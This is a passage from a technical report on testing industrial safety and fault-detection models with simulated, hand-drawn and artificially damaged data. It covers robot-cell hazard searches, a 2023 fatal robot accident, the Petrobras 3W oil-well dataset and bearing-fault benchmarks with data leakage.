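Workflow constraints rule out most of the sequences. For example, a worker cannot put down a part without first picking one up. The group wrote such rules into a *finite state machine*, a model that specifies which steps are possible in each situation, and 266 sequences remained.

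The search then starts with small deviations from the normal cycle. It measures a deviation by its number of basic errors, which are inserting, omitting or replacing a step, or swapping two neighbouring steps. Putting the part down after the last wait instead of before it is one error. The group reasons that real mistakes are mostly a few slips in an otherwise normal routine. This partly restores the preference for likely failures that the first study had removed, but only roughly. Skipping a wait and replacing it with a pointless walk both count as one error, although a worker in a hurry is surely more likely to skip the wait.

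The search first simulates the sequences at the usual walking speed and placement, starting with those closest to normal behaviour. An optimiser then adjusts speed and placement in the riskiest sequences to see if the risk can go higher. Risk is zero while the robot moves slower than a set threshold, typically 250 millimetres per second. Above that speed, it is $e^{-d}$ without contact and $1 + F/F_{\max}$ with contact, where $d$ is the distance between worker and robot, $F$ is the collision force and $F_{\max}$ is the force limit. The group set the alarm at 1.7, which corresponds to a collision at 70% of the force limit.

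The experiments compared random search with two versions of the guided search. The strict version optimises the riskiest sequences first, and the other draws sequences at random, with higher odds for riskier ones. The numbers are averages over ten searches.

| Simulation runs available | Dangerous sequences found, random | Strict order | Weighted draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.2 | 16.9 | 11.9 |
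| 500 | 26.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 |

The weighted draw did worst because it used runs on sequences with little chance of becoming dangerous. The strict version beat random search only with the larger budget, probably because it reserves 60% of its runs for the first phase. With 300 runs, that phase gets 180, so 86 of the 266 sequences are never tried. With 500 runs, every sequence is tried once and 234 runs are left for the optimiser.

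Even with 300 runs, the strict version had one advantage over random search, in that the dangerous sequences it found were closer to the normal cycle, averaging 2.6 errors away compared with 3.0. These sequences are more useful to find if small slips really are more common. Huck and colleagues did not simulate all possible behaviours because it would have taken too much computing time, so it is unknown how many of the 266 sequences are dangerous and what share of the dangerous ones the search found.

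### When the sensor itself can err

All the planted flaws concern the layout or settings of a cell, such as the width of a zone, the position of a fence or a speed limit. The studies exclude random faults, such as a failed component, and assume the robot system always reacts the same way to the same human behaviour. They therefore test the configuration of the safeguards much more than a learned sensing model.

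With a camera and a sensing model, one safe run no longer shows that a sequence is safe, because the same step towards the robot may trigger a stop in bright light and go unnoticed in dim light. For effects that vary, such as the stopping distance, Huck and colleagues suggest assuming the worst case, which for stopping distance is the longest one. But the worst case for a sensing model is that it never detects anybody. Almost every approach to the robot would then end in a collision, and the search would reveal nothing useful about the layout.

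Testers could instead let the algorithm choose the sensor's errors along with the worker's actions. Choosing between "detected" and "missed" at each of the eight steps multiplies the number of possible runs by 256. More seriously, the search would soon settle on a trivial accident, in which the worker walks straight up to the robot and the sensor misses them at every step. To avoid this, the score has to penalise improbable combinations, as it does in adaptive stress testing, but the Karlsruhe group had removed that penalty.

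Such a penalty needs realistic miss rates for different postures, clothing and lighting. It must also account for misses in successive frames, which are often not independent. The simple human figure in these simulations cannot supply those numbers, so they would have to come from testing the sensing model on real images. The search could then show which of the model's errors lead to an injury in a particular cell.

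### A cell where random testing did just as well

Lesage and Alexander faced a related problem in their 2021 study of a collaborative robot, an arm designed to share its workspace with people. Their program measures the arm's speed and its distance from the operator with virtual sensors that have no counterpart in the real cell. They warn that this information may be missing or wrong on real equipment.

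The study is based on a factory process in which an operator puts small metal parts on a bench and a robot arm carries them to a spot welder. The simulation replaces the safety cage with a sensor that stops the arm when someone enters. The researchers drew on a safety analysis for three hazards (two kinds of excessive speed, and a collision) and two unsafe actions (moving while someone is in the cell, and stopping before reaching the target). They varied the starting positions of the arm and operator and switched the speed limit on or off. Six search methods, one of them random, each tried 1,000 configurations, taking about five hours per method on a laptop.

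All six methods produced all five events and covered nearly the same share of the possible pairs of conditions, with 54.82% for random search and 54.96% for the best guided method. No method could have reached 100%, because some pairs are impossible, such as an operator being at the bench and at the welder at the same time. The most likely reason for the tie is that the cell was too dangerous. Only one of the six methods found any configuration without a hazard or an unsafe action, and guided search can improve little on random search when almost every attempt produces one or the other. The Karlsruhe results fit this explanation, because random search never missed the flaws that took the fewest runs to find.

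The study was more useful as a check on the hazard list. Lesage and Alexander had expected every hazard to come with an unsafe action that would serve as a warning, but several hazards occurred without one. For example, the operator could collide with a stationary arm, and none of the listed unsafe actions concerned speed. The simulation also showed that the arm could reach outside the cell and hit someone there. Simulation can therefore expose some gaps in a hazard list that its authors would not notice by rereading it.

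Later research has paid more attention to how people move. VALU3S's *Test Optimization for Simulation-based Human Robot Collaboration* proposes recording real movements and combining them into longer test sequences to run in simulation or on laboratory robots, but it gives no results. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) estimates risk from the robot's speed, its distance from the person's limbs and the direction the person's head faces. In two handovers with the same robot movement, the largest difference came from head direction, because the person in the safer handover stayed focused on the task. Tests with a virtual worker who only walks and bends leave this factor out. *HRIBench* (2026), a benchmark for human-robot collaboration, generates human movements with a motion model. Its developers warn that simulated people cannot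 capture the full variety of real behaviour and that the benchmark is no substitute for real-world safety evaluation.

### The death in Goseong

In November 2023 a robot killed a man at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), he worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether the machine was working properly. The robot's arm, which normally stacked boxes on pallets, grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt.

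The first reports blamed the worker's death on the robot's perception. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) cited a report by the news agency Yonhap that the robot had apparently failed to tell the man from a box of peppers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, lists the death with a similar report, The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot* (2023).

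The police contradicted this account within days. The head of investigations at the local station told reporters that the robot was a simple machine for moving boxes, not an advanced, AI-powered one. A second official, speaking anonymously, said that its sensors were designed to identify boxes. Security footage indicated that the man had approached the robot with a box in his hands, and the official thought this had probably set off the arm. If so, the sensor worked as designed, because it detected a real box.

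The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* reports that problems with the sensor had already delayed the robot's test run by two days, so a defect is possible. Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reports that early evidence pointed more to human error than to the machine. The police made these statements two days after the death, while they were still looking for technical defects. The statements do not explain why the arm could move while a man was within its reach, or what safeguards the cell had.

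The record is therefore too thin to say which test would have prevented the death. If the box did trigger the arm, tests of a person-detection model would have been irrelevant, because nothing in the police account suggests that the robot had one. A search could have found the danger only if its virtual worker could carry boxes. The worker in the first two Karlsruhe studies can't, but the one in the third comes closer because it carries parts. A simple physical trial might also have been enough, with the machine set up as it would be for an inspection and someone holding a box in front of the sensor on a long pole to see whether the arm moves.

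A simulation of normal production leaves out situations such as inspections. The Telegraph cites an American study of 41 deaths involving industrial robots between 1992 and 2017, in which nearly four out of five accidents happened during maintenance. To cover these cases, the search has to start with the worker inside the fence and the power on.

Investigators established more about two similar deaths. *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), from the Western Australian regulator WorkSafe WA, describes a worker at a fertiliser factory who accidentally triggered a light sensor and was trapped by the arm of a stacking robot. The power was on, and people could squeeze through a gap in the fence without setting off any safety device. HSA's *Kildare company fined €75,000 after worker was struck and killed* (2025) reports that an Irish court fined a company in May 2025 after a robot arm killed a worker who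 had entered through a gate that bypassed the safeguards. The Karlsruhe method looks for this kind of fault in the layout of a cell. But in both factories someone had added a gate to the existing installation, so a simulation of the original design would not have contained it. Testers would have to update the model and repeat the search after every such change.

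## Oil wells: real, simulated and hand-drawn events in one dataset

The Brazilian company Petrobras has published 3W, a dataset of oil well events that contains recordings from working wells, runs of a flow simulator, and curves that experts drew by hand. Testers can therefore check results from the artificial events against real ones. The testers of robot cells had hardly any recordings of real accidents for such a check, although they could simulate thousands.

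*A realistic and public dataset with rare undesirable real events* (Vargas, Munaro and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version. Petrobras chose types of event that had caused most of the lost production at one of its units, which lost about 1.5 million barrels in 2016. Most of these events threaten production more than people, so the dataset is useful here mainly for comparing synthetic data with real data.

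### How a blockage appears in the signals

The wells are offshore. Oil rises through a tube in the well, passes a set of valves on the seabed and flows through a pipeline to the platform, where a valve called the *production choke* regulates the flow. Sensors measure pressure and temperature at the bottom of the well, at the seabed valves and near the choke. Version 1 of the dataset has eight signals for each event. The current version has 27, including valve positions (Vargas, Melo Junior and colleagues, 2025, *3W Dataset 2.0.0*). Each signal has one value per second.

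A blockage raises the pressure upstream and lowers it downstream, so an engineer can work out where the blockage is. If the safety valve inside the well closes by mistake, pressure rises at the bottom of the well and falls at the seabed and the platform. If hydrate, an ice-like compound of water and gas, plugs the pipeline, pressure rises at the bottom of the well and the seabed and falls only at the platform. If the choke suddenly narrows, pressure rises at all three points.

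Events also differ in speed. Petrobras staff usually need 5 to 20 minutes of data to confirm that the safety valve has closed. For *scaling*, in which mineral deposits slowly narrow the choke, they need 72 hours.

Experts divide each recording into up to three periods: normal operation, a transient in which the event develops, and a steady state afterwards. An alarm during the transient gives operators time to act. For real events, a committee reviews the labels before a curator approves them.

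The labels still simplify what happens in a well. Each recording has only one type of event, but *Fault detection and classification in oil wells and production/service lines* (Marins, Barros and colleagues, 2021) points out that the safety valve can close while scale is building up in the choke. Some types also overlap. *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells* (Lopes, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) treats "flow instability" and "rapid productivity loss" as symptoms that several of the other events can cause. A model that outputs "hydrate" for a recording labelled "rapid productivity loss" may therefore be marked wrong even if it has identified the cause.

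### Plant records, simulator runs and drawings

The real events come from Petrobras's plant data archives. The company deliberately leaves missing values, outliers and frozen signals in the recordings so that developers have to deal with them, but the archive software fills in values between stored readings to reach one per second. Nobody checked whether each archived signal was assigned to the right sensor or had the right units.

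In version 1, 31% of all signals are missing for an entire event, and just under 10% are frozen at one value throughout. According to the 2025 paper, the simulated and drawn events contain no frozen signals. If so, nearly a fifth of the signals in the real recordings are frozen. The share of missing signals rose to 66% in version 2.0.0. About half of the missing signals are new ones that Petrobras added to the format and left empty in the simulated and drawn events, so the rise does not mean that the real recordings got worse.

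Some frozen signals are harmless, but others hide the event. In one real recording of a sudden rise in the well's water content, the signal from the pressure gauge at the bottom of the well is frozen. A model that relies on this gauge could do well on every simulated event and still miss this real one.

For the simulated events, engineers used OLGA, a program many oil companies use to calculate how oil, gas and water flow together. They varied the main parameters step by step, discarded runs in which the calculation failed or the well did not produce normally, and had the program label the rest automatically. The results contain no noise and all come from one model of one well, so they show only variations of that well. The engineers also simplified the physics, for example by simulating hydrate as a valve closing at a constant rate, although real crystals may not build up so evenly.

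Drawings cover events that are both rare and hard to simulate. An expert draws the curve for each sensor on its own printed chart and marks the scales and the start of each period. A program then scans the paper and converts the curves into numbers. Vargas and colleagues caution that the drawings show only well-known patterns, may reflect the expert's bias, and depend on a steady hand.

| Type of event | Real, version 1 | Real, version 2.0.0 | Simulated, version 2.0.0 | Drawn, both versions |
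|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 597 | 594 | 0 | 0 |
| Abrupt increase in water and sediment | 5 | 4 | 114 | 10 |
| Unwanted closure of the safety valve | 22 | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| Severe slugging (regular surges of gas and liquid) | 32 | 32 | 74 | 0 |
| Flow instability | 344 | 343 | 0 | 0 |
| Rapid productivity loss | 12 | 11 | 439 | 0 |
| Quick restriction of the choke | 6 | 6 | 215 | 0 |
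| Scaling in the choke | 4 | 36 | 0 | 10 |
| Hydrate in the production line | 3 | 14 | 81 | 0 |
| Hydrate in the service line | 0 | 57 | 150 | 0 |
| Total | 1,025 | 1,119 | 1,089 | 20 |

Version 1 had 939 simulated events. The 150 new ones all show hydrate in the service line, a second pipe between the platform and the well.

Of the 1,119 real recordings, 84% show normal operation or flow instability. Only four show an abrupt increase in water and sediment, and only six show a quick restriction of the choke. A model can learn about these two event types almost entirely from simulated recordings.

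### A benchmark with seven training sets

The 2019 paper proposes a benchmark to measure how much the artificial events help. The tester picks one type of event, sets one real event aside and trains seven versions of a model. Three versions learn from a single source (real, simulated or drawn), three learn from two sources, and one learns from all three. The tester then tries all seven on the event set aside and repeats the procedure, setting aside each real event in turn. The main result is the average *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of fault samples the model finds).

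The design would answer a useful question, such as whether a model trained only on drawings can recognise the real event, but it has several weaknesses. It allows two types of event, the increase in water and scaling, on the grounds that both have events from all three sources. However, the paper's table lists no simulated scaling events, so for scaling only three of the seven training sets are distinct: real, drawn, and both together. For the increase in water, all seven exist, but the average covers only five real events, or four in the current version.

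The benchmark also uses only recordings of the chosen event type, so it can't show whether the model confuses that event with others or how often it raises a false alarm in a well where nothing goes wrong.

Vargas and colleagues give no results for this benchmark in their 2019 paper. The dataset's original repository, *3W Dataset* by ricardovvargas, lists a notebook with an experiment for it. Marins and colleagues provide some evidence on the same question because of how they happened to divide their data.

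### Three experiments with a random forest

Marins and colleagues used version 1 of the dataset. They cut each recording into windows of several minutes and calculated nine statistics, such as the mean and the spread, for each signal in a window. A *random forest*, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, classified each window. They left out the hand-drawn events, and also left out scaling because it had too few events. They trained on 1,490 of the remaining events and tested on 470, keeping all windows from one event in the same set.

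In the first experiment, the model only had to distinguish faults from normal operation. It classified 97.1% of the test windows correctly in both the real and the simulated data. The equal figures are misleading because most of the real test recordings show normal operation throughout, and the model got 99.5% of their windows right. In recordings that lead up to a real fault, it recognised only 67.3% of the normal windows, so about a third of them would have caused a false alarm. In the simulated recordings, it recognised 99.0%.

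The second experiment used a separate classifier for each of the seven faults. Every classifier was right in at least 96% of all windows, but the averages again hide false alarms. For the increase in water, the classifier correctly labeled between 17% and 79% of the normal windows before a real event, depending on the settings. For hydrate the figure was 100%, but this measure counts only normal windows, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would also score 100%.

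In the third experiment, a single model classified each window as normal operation or one of the seven faults, and it classified 94.0% of windows correctly. The next table shows its accuracy during the transient, when an alarm is most useful, for the five faults with both real and simulated transients.

| Fault | Training events, real / simulated | Real test events | Correct, real | Correct, simulated |
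|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure of the safety valve | 15 / 11 | 7 | 88.2% | 84.9% |
| Rapid productivity loss | 8 / 340 | 4 | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| Quick restriction of the choke | 4 / 170 | 2 | 15.3% | 98.3% |
| Increase in water and sediment | 3 / 78 | 2 | 45.4% | 99.6% |
| Hydrate in the production line | 0 / 56 | 3 | 0.0% | 98.5% |

All three real hydrate events ended up in the test set, so the model's only training examples of hydrate came from the simulator. This is close to the benchmark's simulated-only training. The model misclassified every window from the real hydrate events, including the normal windows before the blockage, which it labeled as faults.

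Three events are a small sample. Even a model that detects 63% of real hydrate events would miss all three about one time in 20. But 63% is still far below the tested model's performance on simulated events, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The other rows support this, because accuracy on real events was high for the two faults with at least eight real training events and low for those with four or fewer.

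Marins and colleagues conclude that the simulated hydrate events do not resemble the real ones well enough. The constant closing of the valve and the lack of noise may be two reasons. They also retrained the model with only a tenth of the flow instability events, and its accuracy on that fault fell from about 95% to 51%. This shows that the model needs many examples, but not what is wrong with the simulator, since flow instability has no simulated events.

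For testing, the bigger problem is that the scores mix real and simulated events. The paper reports that the model handled 24 of 27 whole hydrate events correctly, but all 24 must have been simulated. Its estimate that the model detects hydrate after 11% of the transient on average must also come only from simulated events. An operator who read only these figures would expect an early warning that the model never gave for a real hydrate event.

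A model can also learn to recognise the simulator. In *Classification of undesirable events in oil well operation*, Turan and Jäschke noticed that two of the eight signals are missing from every simulated event. Most examples of some faults are simulated, so a classifier could use the missing signals to identify those faults. They therefore removed both signals from the real recordings too. Their single decision tree reached an average F1 score of 85% across normal operation and seven faults. But they tested it on real and simulated events together, and hydrate, where it scored 87%, has 81 simulated events and only three real ones. The tree may therefore have the same weakness as the random forest.

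### Learning only what is normal

Since faults are rare, a detector can also learn normal operation alone and flag whatever looks different. The 2019 paper contains a second benchmark for this approach, which Fernandes Jr., Komati and Gazolli (2023) used to compare several methods in *Anomaly detection in oil-producing wells*. For each recording, they trained a separate detector on the first 60% of the normal period, then tested it on the rest of that period and an equal number of fault samples.

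The best method was the *local outlier factor*. It treats each sample as a point in a space of measurements and flags the point as an anomaly if its surroundings are much emptier than those of its nearest neighbours. Using simple statistics such as the mean and the maximum, the method reached an F1 score of 87.0% on real events and 91.5% on simulated ones. With the raw signals, the scores were 85.9% and 92.0%.

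The score of 87.0% is a clear improvement when judged against a detector that raises an alarm for every sample. Half the test samples are faults, so such a detector has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 score of 67%. The best earlier result on this benchmark, 72.7%, was only slightly better. Three of the five methods that Fernandes Jr. and colleagues tried with these statistics scored below 60% on real events, which is worse than the constant alarm would have scored.

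The gap of 4.5 points between simulated and real events is harder to interpret, because the simulated events were used to choose the detector's settings, which tends to raise the score on them. The standard deviation across recordings is more informative. It was 14 points on real events but only 3.5 on simulated ones, so the simulations gave little idea of how badly the detector could do on a single real recording.

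Fernandes Jr. and colleagues expect the results to generalise because the method's lead over the others is statistically significant. The significance test supports that ranking, but they trained each detector on the beginning of the same recording they tested it on, so the scores do not show how a trained detector would perform on another well. An operator could avoid this problem by training a new detector for each well, since normal data are easy to get. That detector would then have to cope with months of normal changes, such as an adjusted choke, whereas the benchmark's normal test data come from the same recording as the training data.

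### Scaling: ten drawings and 36 real events

Expert drawings have received much less attention than simulations. Marins and colleagues left them out to keep their experiment realistic, and Turan and Jäschke left them out because the curves were too coarse. Lopes and colleagues also excluded them.

Drawings could still be useful as test data. A model that fails on one has missed a pattern that an expert considers typical, which is worth investigating. A pass is weak evidence, because the drawing has no missing or frozen signals and real events can look quite different. When Lopes and colleagues asked a language model to identify hydrate in the service line, its first answer was right in only one of 14 cases. They explain that the model's description of this event had all signals falling, while in some real events a pressure or temperature rose sharply or a sensor was offline. An expert who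 draws the typical case could easily leave out the same variations.

Scaling is the best candidate for checking the hand-drawn events against real ones. Version 1 of the dataset had ten drawn scaling events and four real ones, but it now has 36 real ones. A tester could run a model on both groups and see whether the results agree.

The new recordings also make a test on real events alone much stronger. If a model detects all $n$ real scaling events, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate is $0.05^{1/n}$, by the same reasoning as for a run without failures. With four events, the limit is 47%, so a model that misses half of all scaling events could still pass. With 36 events, the limit is 92%.

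Lopes and colleagues gave the language model summary figures from four sensors and a description of each of the nine faults, and asked for the three most likely faults. Its first answer was correct in 38.9% of the 36 scaling cases (95% interval 25% to 55%), and its three answers included the correct fault in 83.3%. Random guessing would give 11% and 33%. The four sensors are at the bottom of the well and on the seabed, so the model had no measurement from the choke, where scaling happens. Lopes and colleagues use the model to check and explain the results of other models, and do not recommend it as a classifier on its own.

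### Why events from the same well count for less

The limit of 92% assumes that the 36 events are independent. The real recordings in version 2.0.0 come from 42 wells, an average of about 27 per well. Events in the same well share sensors, pipes and much the same oil. If scale keeps forming in one choke, a model that recognises it the first time will probably recognise it the next time.

Suppose the 36 events came from six wells, with six events in each. Statisticians often correct for such groups by replacing $n$ with a smaller effective number:

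$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of events per well, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same well. $\rho$ is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if, in each well, the model either detects every event or misses them all.

| Correlation within a well | Effective number of events | Lower limit if the model detects all 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 92% |
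| 0.5 | about 10 | 75% |
| 1 | 6 | 61% |

A perfect result has no misses, so the tester can't tell from it whether misses cluster in certain wells. A cautious tester would therefore use the number of wells as the sample size.

The correction does not help if events from the test wells were also in the training data. The model may then have learned how scaling looks in those wells, and even many successes would be little evidence of how it performs in a new one. Marins and colleagues kept all windows of an event together, as did Turan and Jäschke, but neither group describes such a rule for wells. The benchmark with seven training sets does not separate wells either, since the tester sets aside one event and trains on the others, whichever well they come from. Lopes and colleagues also did not test their language model specifically on unseen wells.

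The name of each real file contains the well number, so a tester can easily remove a whole well from the training data, test on its events and repeat this for every well. However, the rarest faults have too few events to give a precise result. *Unlocking Data-driven Solutions for Oil Wells Monitoring*, a post about the 3W project, suggests that several oil companies pool their labelled recordings to provide more examples of rare events. Testers could also use recordings from other companies to check whether a model works outside Petrobras's wells.

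## Bearing diagnosis: artificial damage against real wear

Petrobras could get examples of well failures only by waiting for them, simulating them or having an expert draw them. Testers of bearing monitors can also damage a good bearing on purpose and run it on a test rig. The sensor and noise are then real, and only the damage is artificial. Some research groups have also worn bearings out on rigs, so testers can check whether a model trained on artificial damage recognises damage that developed by itself.

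Most of the cost of bearing faults comes from downtime. These faults cause 40 to 70% of failures in electric drives and motors, according to statistics cited in *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* (Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues, 2016).

### How a vibration sensor reveals a pit

A ball bearing has an inner ring, an outer ring and a row of balls between them. Usually the inner ring turns with the shaft and the outer ring stays still in the housing. When a ball rolls over a pit in one of the rings, the small impact makes the bearing and its support vibrate briefly. A sensor on the housing picks up these vibrations, and the time between impacts depends on which ring has the pit.

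The balls roll between a moving surface and a still one, so they travel around the bearing at a little under half the speed of the shaft. If the shaft makes $f_r$ turns per second and there are $n$ balls, the number of balls that pass a given point on the outer ring each second is

$$f_o = \frac{n}{2}\, f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\varphi\right)$$

Here $d$ is the diameter of a ball, $D$ is that of the circle through the centres of the balls, and $\varphi$ is the angle at which the balls press on the rings. Lessmeier's group used bearings with eight balls of 6.75 mm on a circle of 28.55 mm, and an angle of zero. At 1,500 turns per minute, or 25 per second, the formula gives 4 × 25 × (1 − 0.236) = 76.4 knocks per second, or 76.4 Hz. The group's spectrum for a bearing with a pitted outer ring has its peak at 76.25 Hz. For a pit in the inner ring, the minus sign becomes a plus and the result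 is 123.6 Hz.

A simple formula is enough to diagnose damage that produces knocks of steady strength, but a sensing model is needed for other damage. A pit in the inner ring moves as the ring turns, so its knocks get stronger and weaker. Wear or corrosion can also roughen a long stretch of the ring, producing a broad rumble that is hard to separate from other noise.

### Two collections of damaged bearings

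The most widely used test data come from Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. The university's *Apparatus & Procedures* describes a two-horsepower motor whose bearings have pits 0.18 to 1.02 mm wide. Engineers made the pits with electric sparks, one per bearing, then ran the damaged bearings at four motor loads and recorded vibrations at both ends of the motor. The university's *Normal Baseline Data* lists only four recordings of the undamaged motor, one for each load.

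Lessmeier and colleagues at Paderborn University in Germany built a dataset of 32 bearings. Six are healthy and 12 have artificial damage from sparks, a drill or a hand-held electric engraver. The other 14 come from an accelerated life test, in which the group ran 108 bearings with thin oil and a heavier load than usual until some failed. About 70% of the damage from this test was pitting from metal fatigue, and most of the rest was dents from debris. The group calls this damage real, although none of these bearings had worked in a factory. Bearings in factories last a long time, and technicians usually replace a damaged one before it fails, so recordings of advanced damage are scarce.

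### From artificial to real damage

Lessmeier and colleagues tested whether models trained on artificial damage can diagnose real damage. They trained seven methods on one healthy bearing and six artificially damaged ones, then tested them on another healthy bearing and ten with real damage. Each method classified recordings as healthy, damaged on the inner ring or damaged on the outer ring. For comparison, they also trained the methods without artificial damage, using three healthy bearings, three with real inner-ring damage and three with real outer-ring damage, and tested them on six others. They repeated this for ten different divisions of the bearings into training and test sets.

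| Method (vibration signals) | Accuracy on real damage after training on artificial damage | Accuracy on real damage after training on real damage |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65.9% | 98.3% |
| Random forest | 64.1% | 98.3% |
| Boosted trees | 62.3% | 83.3% |
| Neural network | 65.5% | 44.2% |
| Support vector machine | 65.5% | 75.8% |
| Extreme learning machine | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 62.5% |
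| Majority vote of all seven | 75.0% | 98.3% |

The group concludes that artificial damage alone is not sufficient training data for a realistic application. The table mostly supports this, but three of the seven methods did worse after training on real damage. The two tests also contain different mixtures of classes. If healthy bearings and both kinds of damage had counted equally in the first test, as they did in the second, the majority vote would have scored 82% instead of 75%.

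The vote recognised every healthy recording and every recording of inner-ring damage, but it labelled 55 of the 100 recordings of outer-ring damage as inner-ring damage. This mistake would not matter to a technician who replaces the whole bearing. As a simple fault detector, the vote had no missed detections and no false alarms. However, the test included only ten damaged bearings, so the miss rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for any run without failures. It also included only one healthy bearing, which gives almost no evidence about false alarms.

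Results were worse when the input was the motor's electric current, which can be measured without an extra sensor and so would suit small, cheap motors. After training on artificial damage, the best method classified 60.9% of the recordings correctly and labelled four of the 200 recordings of damaged bearings as healthy.

The group suspects that spark-cut and drilled defects differ from natural ones because their edges are too sharp. They used the engraver to make shallower, irregular pits that look more like fatigue damage. But the training set mixed all three types, so the experiment can't show whether engraved pits are a better substitute. Later work, such as *A Robust Deep Learning System for Motor Bearing Fault Detection* (2023), has adopted both of the group's tests.

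### The same bearing in training and test

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault diagnosis*, could not reproduce the 98.3%, although they used nearly the same Paderborn bearings and also kept training and test bearings apart. Their best model averaged 79.6% on their main measure, the *AUROC*, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random recording with a certain fault than to one without it. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC and accuracy are different measures, so the 79.6% and the 98.3% are not directly comparable, but the benefit of training on real damage may be smaller than the table suggests.

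Vieira and colleagues were mainly interested in a more common problem, *data leakage*, in which the test data share something with the training data that reveals the answer but will not be available in service. Every bearing vibrates slightly differently, so if recordings of one damaged bearing are in both sets, a model can recognise the bearing and repeat its label without having learned the signs of damage. Separating the recordings by motor load does not prevent this, because the same bearing ran at every load.

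They demonstrated the effect on the Case Western data by training a neural network on just three recordings, one from a bearing with a damaged inner ring, one from a bearing with a damaged outer ring and one from a bearing with a damaged ball. They did this for 12 such sets and tested each network on different groups of recordings.

| Test recordings (Case Western) | AUROC, raw signal | AUROC, frequency spectrum |
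|---|---|---|
| Last fifth of the recordings used for training | 100% | 100% |
| Same bearings at other motor loads | 100% | 99.96% |
| Other bearings, with a different size of defect | 63.2% | 64.3% |

In earlier studies, accuracy had similarly fallen from nearly 100% to between 40 and 60% after a stricter split. But a stricter split usually leaves fewer bearings for training, which could explain part of the drop. Vieira and colleagues ruled this out by comparing the same trained network's results on the other loads and on the other bearings. They could not separate the effect of a new bearing from that of a new defect size, because each defect size in the Case Western data is on a different bearing. A network that had learned the pattern of knocks should have done better on both new bearings and new defect sizes.

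In the Paderborn data, the AUROC for the raw signal was 54% on unseen bearings, 87% on the same bearings under a different load or speed, and 99% on repeat measurements under the same conditions. This suggests that changing the operating conditions makes a test harder but not independent.

Leakage can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Vieira and colleagues generated artificial data for 48 bearings in which no classifier could exceed 90.3% accuracy without leakage. When the training and test data shared bearings, scores rose above that limit. In that setting, a model with more capacity to memorise scored higher than a small decision tree, but the tree did better on unseen bearings when trained on at least four.

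The recordings of healthy bearings are the hardest part of the Case Western data to divide between training and test sets. Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, proposed splitting the data by defect size, so that no damaged bearing appears in both sets. They still had to divide the healthy recordings by load, which put the same healthy bearings in both sets. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) notes that any division of the healthy recordings causes leakage, because they all come from one pair of bearings.

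Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by using the healthy bearing at the opposite end of the motor from each damaged one. They trained on healthy signals from one end and tested on healthy signals from the other. With this split and more training bearings than in the leakage experiment, a random forest reached an AUROC of 85%. At a setting that found 90% of the faults, its false-alarm rate was 27% for inner-ring faults, 42% for outer-ring faults and 35% for ball faults, each measured on signals without that fault. A maintenance team would soon stop trusting a monitor with so many false alarms, a problem that the near-perfect scores from the leaky tests would have hidden.

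The practice is still widespread. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025, ten of them drawn at random from one journal. Eight split their recordings at random, nine split them by operating condition, and one did not explain its split. All but one reported results of 97% or higher.

### Simulated knocks

A simulator can produce many more defects than a workshop can. In *A Study on the Use of Simulation Data for Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis*, presented at the European safety conference ESREL, Braig, Mauthe and Zeiler (2025) tested whether simulated signals help a model diagnose faults in measured signals. They recorded signals from several types of roller bearing on two test rigs, at two speeds and two loads. The bearings were healthy or had a fault in the inner ring, the outer ring or a roller.

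Their simulator treats the bearing and its support as a weight on a damped spring. Each time a roller passes the defect, the weight receives a knock and vibrates as

$$x(t) = \frac{J}{m\omega_d}\, e^{-\zeta\omega_n t}\sin(\omega_d t)$$

where $J$ is the strength of the knock, $m$ is the mass, $\zeta$ is the damping, and $\omega_n$ and $\omega_d$ are the natural frequencies without and with damping. The group adjusted these values to match measured vibrations from an outer-ring fault. They then added noise, small changes in speed and some slipping of the rollers.

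To transfer what a network learns from the simulation, one method first trained it on simulated signals only, then retrained its deeper layers on labelled measurements while keeping the other layers fixed, and finally retrained the whole network on the same measurements. Another method, which needed no labels for the measurements, trained a network to classify faults while making simulated and measured signals hard to tell apart.

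The table shows the results for a convolutional network, which detects short patterns in a signal. Guessing among the four classes would give 25%.

| Training data | Accuracy on measured signals | Accuracy on simulated signals |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 59.7% | 97.3% |
| Measured only | 92.0% | 43.3% |
| Simulated, then measured | 92.8% | 55.3% |
| Simulated, plus measured without labels | 56.7% | 91.2% |

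Adding simulated signals raised the convolutional network's accuracy on measured signals by 0.8 points, and that of the two other types of network by between 0.9 and 2 points. These gains are small compared with the variation between bearing types and repetitions, which had a standard deviation of 13 points or more for the convolutional network. With only two measured recordings per combination of conditions instead of ten, the convolutional network gained 7.7 points (from 72.9% to 80.6%), although one of the other networks hardly improved. Simulation therefore seems most useful when measurements are scarce.

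The right-hand column matters more to testers. A tester with only simulated signals would have chosen the network that scored 97.3% and rejected the one that scored 43.3%, although the rejected network was far better on measured signals. The simulated oil-well events were too lenient a test, but the simulated bearing test also fails a network that works on the rig.

Even the 92% is probably too high for a new bearing. Braig and colleagues randomly split the recordings of each bearing type, so the same bearings probably appeared in both the training and test data. The group calls the measured faults real but also writes about introducing them, which suggests that someone damaged the bearings on purpose.

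### Building a test suite from damaged bearings

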